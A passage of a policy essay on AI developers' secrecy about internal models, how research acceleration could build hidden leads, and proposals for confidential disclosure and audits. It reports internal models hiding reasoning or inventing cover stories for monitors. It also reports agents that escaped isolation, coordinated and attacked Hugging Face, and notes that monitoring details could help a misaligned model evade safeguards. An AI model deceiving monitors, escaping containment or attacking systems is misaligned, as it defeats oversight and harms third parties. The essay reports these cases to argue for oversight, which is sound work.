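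Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. He pointed out that the value of a lead depends on how much changes while it lasts. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the 1940s, a lead of five months would cover about as much change as the American lead of 49 months. A lead can become more valuable in this way even if every developer speeds up equally, as long as the followers stay the same number of months behind.

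Hanson and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mainly about copying. If AI also helps followers hire, imitate and rediscover ten times as fast, the five-month lead shrinks to two weeks and the old balance returns. If followers can't learn from a product until it appears, the lead can stay at five months or grow. Hanson's argument works best when companies sell what they invent, and Apollo Research explained why an AI company might stop doing so.

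### A model that helps to build the next one

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a loop that could run entirely inside one company. A developer trains a model that is good at AI research and has it help the human researchers build a better model, which then helps build the next. In each round, the models can do more of the work and people less. Until now, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress and predict it fairly well, but they would see little of this loop unless the company released its models.

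A company whose model could do the work of AI researchers would have several reasons not to release it. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that went from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain more by using the model than by selling it. Selling it would also let competitors use it for their own research. If the first company to match human ability will capture most of the market, it makes sense for a company to keep quiet until then so that competitors don't race harder.

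Stix and colleagues give two early examples of companies keeping models private for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither delay made the company dominant. Anthropic missed the chance to be first and OpenAI got the users, which supports the doubters' view that companies lose a lot by holding models back. But those models couldn't do much AI research, so keeping them private brought little benefit. A model that doubles the speed of research could help a company enough to outweigh those losses.

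The Apollo report warns that such a loop could let a company accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. It adds that the company might give only a few people access, perhaps just its executives and board, so very few people could object. In 2025 the argument rested mostly on reasoning from incentives, and the report acknowledged how little outsiders knew about internal deployment.

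### A simple model of the lead

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a firm progresses *m* times as fast as its rivals for *T* months. One month of ordinary progress is what a rival achieves on its own in a month. The firm makes *mT* months of progress and each rival makes *T*, so the firm's extra progress is (*m* − 1)*T*. If a share *s* of that extra progress reaches the rivals, the firm's lead grows by

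(*m* − 1)(1 − *s*)*T* months of ordinary progress.

With *m* = 4 and *T* = 6, the firm does 24 months of work while its rivals do six. Its lead grows by 18 months if nothing leaks and by nine if half does. The table shows other results for six months.

| Speed relative to rivals | Nothing leaks | Half leaks | 90 percent leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.2 months |
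| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 4 times | 18 months | 9 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 times | 54 months | 27 months | 5.4 months |

Leakage can matter more than speed. A firm that works four times as fast as its rivals but leaks 90 percent of its extra progress to them gains a smaller lead than a firm that works twice as fast and leaks half.

The lead also depends on how long discoveries take to reach rivals. Suppose rivals eventually learn everything, but always three months late. A firm moving four times as fast as they do would get nine months ahead, and its lead would then hold steady because its earlier discoveries would leak as fast as it made new ones. But if the firm permanently kept half of its extra progress secret, it would be 36 months ahead after two years, and its lead would still be growing. A doubter therefore needs to show that secrets eventually get out in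 full, since partial leaks only slow the lead's growth.

The value of *m* can also change, as it does in the loop the Apollo report describes. If the firm's models make it twice as fast as its rivals for six months and four times as fast for the next six, it gains 24 months on them in that year if nothing leaks.

### What computing limits do to speed

The strongest reason to expect a small *m* is that researchers have to wait for experiments, which need chips. If AI speeds up everything except the waiting, the waiting soon takes up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it ran into this law when its models started writing much more code and people couldn't review it fast enough.

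Suppose half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, so the overall speedup *m* is about 1.8, and six months without leaks add about five months to the firm's lead. With no waiting, *m* would be 10 and the lead would grow by 54 months. If the waiting stayed the same, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the project's speed. To reach *m* = 4, the firm would have to cut the waiting from 50 days to less than 25.

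AI might do that by making experiments more efficient. If it also halves the computing needed for the same results, the project takes 30 days, *m* rises to about 3.3 and the lead grows by 14 months. There is some evidence that AI can help here. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they are weak evidence about full-scale training.

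Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that limited computing power will soon stop AI from speeding up its own development, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

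### Close rivals

The public evidence from late 2026 mostly supports those who doubt that a firm could hold a decisive lead in secret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models on sale by about three months.

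The lead model makes the tie more informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025. If OpenAI had continued at the old rate and nothing had leaked, Anthropic would have gained about 12 months on it by the following October. The released models show no such gap. One likely explanation is that OpenAI accelerated too. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so its figure isn't an estimate of *m*, which compares a firm with its rivals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports another METR estimate, that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the measured capabilities of OpenAI's models hadn't sped up by nearly as much. It is also possible that ideas leaked, or that Anthropic got ahead but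 hadn't released the models that would show it.

METR's estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain it. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research.

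Direct tests of automated research also support the doubters. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If models can't yet invent better methods than a company's competitors use, the company can't build a large lead by leaving them to work alone.

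Anthropic's own research gives a more mixed picture. In one project, its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97 percent using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked Mythos Preview what to do next. A second model judged its suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

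These results suggest that AI in the first half of 2026 was very good at carrying out research but less good at deciding what to research. Such AI would still let a small group of good researchers get much more done, which is compatible with an *m* of 2 but not obviously with an *m* of 10. Owen and Bye tested models that outsiders could use, and the companies' best models may do better.

Doubters can also point out that the public knows about the acceleration because Anthropic has published so much about it. Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the company had promised detailed information about how AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by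 the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. A company that wanted to hide AI that builds its own successors would be unlikely to announce it in advance. Axios also notes that the announcement suits a company whose brand depends on being the responsible developer. A developer with a different brand, or with nothing to sell, might have no reason to do the same.

### Why public scores say little about unreleased models

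The near-tie is between the models that companies chose to sell. A company normally releases a model good enough to win customers, and it gains little by releasing a far better one. Competition therefore makes public models similar in capability even when the companies' unreleased models differ widely.

Suppose two developers each sell a model that scores 174 on the Epoch index. The first has nothing better, while the second has an internal model that scores 190. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the second developer is almost 14 months ahead, even though the public ranking shows a tie.

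Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tie on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a gap between them on tasks from Epoch's own work. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher. If two models that anyone can test can differ this much despite tying on the index, the index is a poor guide to models that outsiders have never used.

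A company might hold back a stronger model for safety reasons as well as strategic ones. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Researchers said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. If many developers become more reluctant to release models, public scores will become a worse guide to what they have built.

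### What unreleased models have done

Some evidence about unreleased models is public. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, and presented it. A person who looked only at the models on sale could not have known that any AI could produce these results.

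The same results show that companies reveal secrets voluntarily, since a famous proof is excellent publicity. But the companies chose what to show and when, and a proof doesn't help a competitor build the model that found it. They would have more reason to hide a breakthrough in training methods, which would attract less publicity and be more useful to competitors.

Mills's report of far more powerful unreleased models at both companies relies on anonymous sources and doesn't measure the gap, so "far more powerful" could mean three months of progress or twelve. The report does suggest that the two rivals reached this point at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better than Bostrom's. But two evenly matched companies can both be far ahead of everyone else. Competition limits what each can do to the other, but the public still depends on them for information about what their models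 can do.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence that public information can mislead. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos brought one jump in capability and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the internal models makes the acceleration clear. Even specialists had underestimated it. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. They needed the company's private data to see that its pace had roughly doubled.

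Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had also typically been too high. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but that the subject had become too important to keep secret, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

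This weakens the argument that computing makes a lead visible. Outsiders can still estimate how many chips a company has, but they had misjudged how much computing its models needed and found out only because the company told them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a less closely watched group might soon be able to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the company's statement covers most of the released models, so the most capable ones may have used more computing.

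Tracking any single number has a similar weakness, because a company could keep improving its models while the number outsiders were watching barely moved. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, Radar Digital notes, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than the company's o3 but scored 12 points lower on the same index.

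### Where the doubt runs out

Skeptics who claim only that no company had a decisive lead in late 2026 are probably right. At least two developers seem to have much stronger models than they sell, both have probably sped up, and models still struggle to invent good training methods by themselves.

The doubt is much weaker as a prediction. It depends on *m* staying modest or lasting only a short time, and METR found nothing obvious that would hold it down over the next year. It also depends on secrets continuing to leak, but fewer people need to know them as AI does more of the research, and rivals can learn less from a company's best models if it sells them less. The same development that raises *m* could therefore lower *s*. A company moving at twice its rivals' speed, with half of its extra progress leaking, gains three months on them in six months. At four times their speed, with a tenth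 leaking, it gains about 16 months in the same period.

Nobody knows how many months' lead would be decisive. A government can send police to a data center or cut off its power, and no drug company or AI developer could easily resist that today. But officials do this only when they know they have a reason to. Secrecy can therefore make it harder to stop a firm whose lead is still small enough for an informed government to act against, so whether a lead is decisive depends partly on whether it is hidden.

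This doubt can also conflict with other arguments for secrecy. If good ideas reach rivals within weeks, a developer loses little by publishing them, and secrecy does little to reward research or to keep American methods from China. But if secrecy does protect a valuable lead, leads can last. A defender of secrecy can consistently hold that secrets last long enough for a firm to make money but not long enough for it to gain power. That claim depends on the particular values of *m*, *s* and *T*, which the developer knows much more about than anyone it is trying to reassure.

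Many serious harms don't require a decisive lead. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. That could happen at a company level with its rivals or behind them. OpenAI had no known decisive lead when its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to 凤凰网, McCandlish said that relying only on the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations had left that incident outside regulation.

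A temporary lead can also leave other people too little time to prepare. Anthropic says that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in important software, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The difficulty was fixing them fast enough. If a developer kept such a model secret for six months, the software's owners would have six months less to make repairs before somebody else built a similar model or stole this one. Fast-moving rivals make a decisive lead less likely, but they would make this problem worse because attackers would get the same ability sooner.

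If a company kept its best model to itself from January to July and its rate of progress tripled, it would gain a year on its rivals, or six months if half of its extra progress reached them. Neither lead would obviously put it beyond the government's control. But if its agents escaped in March, a competitor catching up by the following year would do little to help the people whose computers they entered.

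## Which disclosures survive the arguments for secrecy

The arguments for secrecy are easier to judge when applied to specific questions than to disclosure in general. Several groups drew up such questions in 2026, partly because the first disclosure laws had left a gap. A January workshop report from CSET found that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, and that the new laws did not focus on measuring such research.

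### Fifteen questions about internal models

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed fifteen questions about models that do sensitive work inside a developer. They sorted the questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and considered how answering the questions in each group could do harm.

On capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to the ones it sells, where their abilities differ sharply, how they score on a few tests of AI research skill, and how much of its internal computing for running models they use. Competitors could learn from the answers about a new training run long before release. If they saw computing shift toward internal research, they might also feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore give regulators the sensitive answers first and publish them after a short delay, or publish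 broad summaries instead of exact figures.

The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process human experts review. Competitors could use the answers to learn where AI helps most. The answers could also embarrass a company whose models work for days with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting can't fully prevent this, because regulators may not like what they read. But embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, since embarrassing a company doesn't help its rivals build a better model.

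Suppose a developer's engineers make 100 changes a week to its training software, and experts review 90 of them. AI agents then raise the number of changes to 1,000 a week, and the experts review 150. They are reviewing more changes than before, but the share they review has fallen from 90 percent to 15 percent. A regulator could learn a lot from that share about how well people supervise the work, while a competitor would learn very little about how to copy it.

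A developer's safety disclosures would cover its monitoring and other safeguards, how it tested whether a model could fool them, and how its models score on tests for misalignment. Hackers could use a detailed description to get around the safeguards, and so could a misaligned model that read it. Furniture makers don't face that second risk. Charnock and colleagues think a company can safely publish how it trains its models to behave well, but should show the details of its monitoring only to trusted outsiders. Those outsiders can also improve the monitoring. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

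The governance questions cover which uses of internal models the company forbids, who has access, what worrying behavior its staff watch for and how they would respond. A company that has to publish unflattering answers may stop looking for problems. It could also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. Both are reasons to let companies report some findings in confidence.

Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four questions that are useful and cheap to answer:

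- What worrying behavior does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use?
- How much of the training process do human experts review?

None of these requires the company to disclose how fast its research is moving, the most important fact in the example of the model kept for six months.

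### A quarterly report on automated research

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The proposal would make developers report how they use AI to develop new models and would give the federal government a closer look at that work. ARI's August blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, explains in detail how such reporting could work.

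The blueprint adapts the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. Each developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. If this changed materially between reports, the developer would have four business days after discovering the change to file another report. An auditor would be able to check the main figures, such as the share of computing used for work AI does autonomously. Estimates that are easier to skew, such as how many researchers the AI's work is equivalent to, would only supplement them. Developers would also report what share of the AI's work people examine, and whether reviewers have enough time and information to catch a problem before the company uses the results.

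The reports would go to the federal government in confidence, and trade secrets in them would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual government report on the whole industry. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection partly answers the worry that companies will avoid looking for problems, although a truthful report could still lead to an inspection.

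The rules would cover a company that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test counts spending instead of revenue, it could cover a laboratory that sells nothing. The first test is weaker because, as ARI acknowledges, more efficient methods may let models trained with less computing match frontier models. ARI would therefore have the regulator review the threshold regularly. This may already be happening, since Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold.

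The annual industry report needs care because it would cover so few companies that an average could reveal one company's figure. If five developers' research has sped up by an average of 1.6 times, a competitor that correctly guesses that four of them are at 1.2 can work out that the fifth is at 3.2. A year is also a long time between reports, since a developer moving three times as fast as before does in that time what used to take three years.

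Other proposals differ on who should receive the information. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, generally favors publication and would reserve only particularly sensitive facts for the US government, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) would rely on securities law. It would add an item for AI incidents to the short reports that listed companies file, and reverse changes from 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. A developer's duties would then no longer depend on how it raises money. But the companies would still report what matters to investors, who can lose no more than their shares are worth.

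### Which argument applies to which secret

The table shows which arguments for secrecy apply to each kind of information, and how strongly.

| Kind of information | Public disclosure | Confidential disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and weights | Innovation, property and foreign rivals: very strong | Innovation and foreign rivals: strong if officials take copies, weak if they inspect on site |
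| What unreleased models can do | Foreign rivals: strong while the weights are poorly guarded. Innovation and speech: moderate | Foreign rivals: weak, because of possible leaks |
| Research acceleration | Innovation: moderate for a single figure, strong for the evidence behind it. Speech and foreign rivals: moderate | Innovation: weak for the figure, moderate for the evidence |
| Dangerous incidents | Foreign rivals: strong for technical details until the flaw is fixed. Others: weak | All: very weak |

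The table leaves out two of the five arguments. The first, that the company has obeyed the law, can be made about any secret and doesn't help decide what the law should require. The second is doubt that a firm could hold a decisive lead in secret. This removes one reason to ask about capabilities and acceleration, but it isn't a reason to hide them, and it is irrelevant to incidents.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest against requiring developers to publish their weights or training methods. Rivals at home and abroad would gain most from these, the company would have a good claim to compensation, and nobody could undo publication. Neither Charnock and colleagues nor ARI asks for such a requirement. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that outsiders may sometimes need access to databases or weights to judge how dangerous a model is, but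 an inspector can have that access on the company's premises.

The case for disclosure is clearest for confidential incident reports. The attack on Hugging Face shows that a report can be useful without revealing anything a rival could use for training. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, recounts that most of the agents that carried it out were copies of an unreleased research model, and that OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and coordinated the attack. Another developer could use this account to check its own tests for the same weakness.

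*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI announced an incident, other developers quickly found similar ones of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Those incidents came to light only because OpenAI spoke up. A defender of secrecy could say that no law required OpenAI to do so, but without such a law, it might keep quiet next time.

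Matias and Zhang also point out that reports from frontier developers won't cover everything. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can run on their own computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers might not know if somebody released such a worm, which is a reason to collect reports from other sources too.

### A figure for research acceleration

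The hard case is whether a developer should publish how much faster its research has become. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much a published figure can change forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers working without AI. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that after METR published its estimate, everyone in the group who made a forecast expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If full-time forecasters had to revise their views that much, legislators had little chance of guessing correctly.

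The figure also let an outsider check the company. On November 6, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's public report with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential version. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's comparison of the versions.

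Developers have also published much of the sensitive news themselves. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Competitors who have read Anthropic's figures already know that automating research works.

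The evidence behind a figure is more sensitive than the figure itself, because it can show which tasks a company has automated and how. A developer could publish the figure and show the evidence only to a regulator or auditor. The public would then have to trust whoever checked the evidence, as it has to trust METR about Anthropic.

A single number can also mislead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that capability tests, the main data available, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated, or whether that automation is speeding up capabilities more than safety. Lorica (2026), who is skeptical of new AI rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether it counts as AI improving itself when an engineer uses a coding agent to improve the training software. He raises this as an objection to a ban, which would need a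 precise definition. A reporting rule can work with a rougher definition, as long as every company uses the same one and reports several measures.

### Would an announcement start a race?

If a developer announces that its research has tripled in speed, its rivals may take computing power away from safety work, or supervise their own AI less, to catch up. Publication could therefore make everyone less safe. Because of this risk, Charnock and colleagues recommend confidential reports for computing figures that might make a race worse.

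But secrecy can also cause a race. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Soviet secrecy kept the fear alive. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few such missiles. By then the United States had committed to a large buildup, and it kept building, so the race continued even though the fear had proved unfounded.

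Whether publication makes a race more or less likely depends on what rivals already suspect. Suppose they will race if they think there is at least a 30 percent chance that a competitor has tripled its speed. If they think the chance is 40 percent, they race when they have no figures. With reliable figures, they race only if the tripling is real, which by their own estimate has a 40 percent chance. But if they think the chance is 10 percent, they don't race without figures, and publication starts a race in one case out of ten.

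The objection is weaker because leading developers had good reason to suspect one another by late 2026, but it is still a good argument against a sudden announcement by one company. Regular reports from every developer would be less alarming, especially if the public version gave a range, such as "two to four times", and was published after a delay of a few months. A confidential report to the government avoids most of the problem, unless officials respond by urging American companies to go faster.

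### Redactions that outsiders can't check

A disclosure law does little if companies can redact whatever they like. Hattingh examined four state bills, including those that led to the laws in California and New York, and found that they let developers make any redaction they considered necessary to protect a trade secret. None set out a process for contesting a redaction. The enacted California law also lets the company make the first decision about what to redact.

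Even honest redactions can defeat the purpose of disclosure. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and nobody outside could judge whether it worked. Companies can also redact information that is only arguably a trade secret, because such claims are usually tested only in lawsuits. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that, Hattingh notes, the mere fact that a developer has achieved some capability could qualify, so the company in the six-month example might redact the tripling itself.

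Hattingh proposes that companies no longer be allowed to use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, though they could still withhold it for security reasons. Companies would also have to submit their redactions to the state attorney general and justify them. If the attorney general challenged a redaction, the company could suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secrecy claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so.

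In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) oppose exceptions of the first kind. They argue that removing whole areas of public interest from trade secret protection would create uncertainty, cover too much and still fail to inform people. They would rather involve third parties to protect the public's interest. Hattingh's first change is open to this criticism, since a developer choosing a new safety test would have to guess whether officials would later make it publish the details. His second change avoids most of this criticism, because a state can reject a false claim of secrecy without weakening protection for genuine secrets.

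METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how a third party can help. METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. A developer with something to hide could also decline to invite METR, though an attorney general with legal powers could prevent that.

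### Checking what developers report

Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify answers to their questions, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because false statements would leave a written record. This record is a reasonable deterrent when somebody is likely to discover the truth later, as customers might with a model they can use, but it deters less when the model never leaves the company.

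A November report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Ziosi helped to write, describes verification by government bodies as half of California's approach. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen the system of people and organizations that evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This criticism is fair, because California's law gives the state summaries but no right to examine a model.

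ARI would give government examiners that right and assign each developer a standing team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private auditors could take over some of the work later. To keep the auditors independent, developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator controls, and the law would cap how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer.

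Computing records could also help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log what its chips are doing, let auditors check the logs and publish the totals. In its example, a developer racing ahead spends 66 percent of its computing on improving capabilities, and one that is holding back spends 20 percent. The paper argues that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to tell those two developers apart, though a company could still hide a shift of a few percentage points. The totals also wouldn't show how much the company had learned from each experiment.

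### Sharing reports between states

Reports must also reach officials who can use them. New York has begun registering large developers, which must sign up by January 1, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. He argues this would require no new legislation.

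Sharing reports across states helps most with incidents. If New York receives a report that one developer's agents escaped from a test, and California receives a similar report about another developer, an official who sees both can spot a pattern that neither state would notice alone. States without their own reporting law would also learn about dangers to their residents.

Sharing reports among states raises the risk of leaks. If 50 states each held a copy, with the same 5 percent yearly risk per holder as in the earlier example, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 92 percent. A shared platform is safer if officials can read reports without downloading them, but a single stolen password could expose everything on it. States could therefore share accounts of incidents widely, since these contain little that a rival wants, but they have much less reason to share evidence about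 a company's research speed.

### Reports that nobody uses

Even accurate reports can become a formality, with lawyers repeating last quarter's wording and officials filing it. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. On this view, a company could honestly report that it barely supervises its AI without having to change anything.

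American factories have had to publish estimates of the toxic chemicals they release since the late 1980s. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade, so disclosure can change behavior even without new limits. But Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton found in 2006 that air monitors sometimes recorded smaller declines than the companies reported. Both results support asking AI developers for comparable numbers instead of written descriptions, and having someone check those numbers.

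Critics also doubt that regulators have enough skilled people to do this. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of the "critical" incidents companies must report. It adds that OpenAI's plan for federal AI rules would have the government develop the missing measurements with the companies being measured. Hiring is also difficult because governments and AI companies compete for the same few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

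The number of reports is manageable, though. If ten developers each filed four a year, 20 specialists working 220 days each could spend a combined 110 working days on each report. ARI suggests recruiting them under the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. IFP's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The staffing objection is a good reason to limit reporting to a few companies and a few useful questions. Incidents need faster attention than quarterly reports, so a regulator that can handle only one should start with incidents.

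### What the company owed between January and July

The developer in the six-month example finishes a model in January, finds that its rate of progress has tripled, and tells no one until July. What the developer should have disclosed is different in each row of the table.

The company could keep its training methods and weights secret from the public throughout, and it did not need to send the government a copy. But it should have told officials how well it was protecting the weights, because a theft would harm many people outside the company.

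The company should also have told the government in January, in confidence, that the model existed and what dangerous abilities it had. Foreign hackers would have learned from an immediate public announcement that there was something worth stealing. The company could have delayed a general public description until it had secured the weights, but it should not have waited until it had something ready to sell.

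The company should have told the government about the tripling just as quickly. ARI's plan would have given it four business days after the discovery to report it, and inspectors could then have asked who was supervising the research. Publishing a rounded figure in April would be a reasonable compromise if every large developer had to do the same. By then the company would have done research that would have taken nine months at its old speed, compared with 18 months by July. If it was unsure whether research was going two or four times as fast, it should have reported that range instead of waiting for a better estimate.

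If nothing went wrong, the firm had no incident to report. But if its agents had broken into another company's computers in March, it should have warned the victim immediately, told the regulator within days, and published an account once the victim had fixed the weakness.

Current American law requires only part of this. California would have received a confidential summary of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but that summary would not have had to mention the tripling, so the company might have broken no law by keeping the speedup secret. It could defend not announcing the figure in January, but none of the five arguments gives it a good reason for not telling the government.
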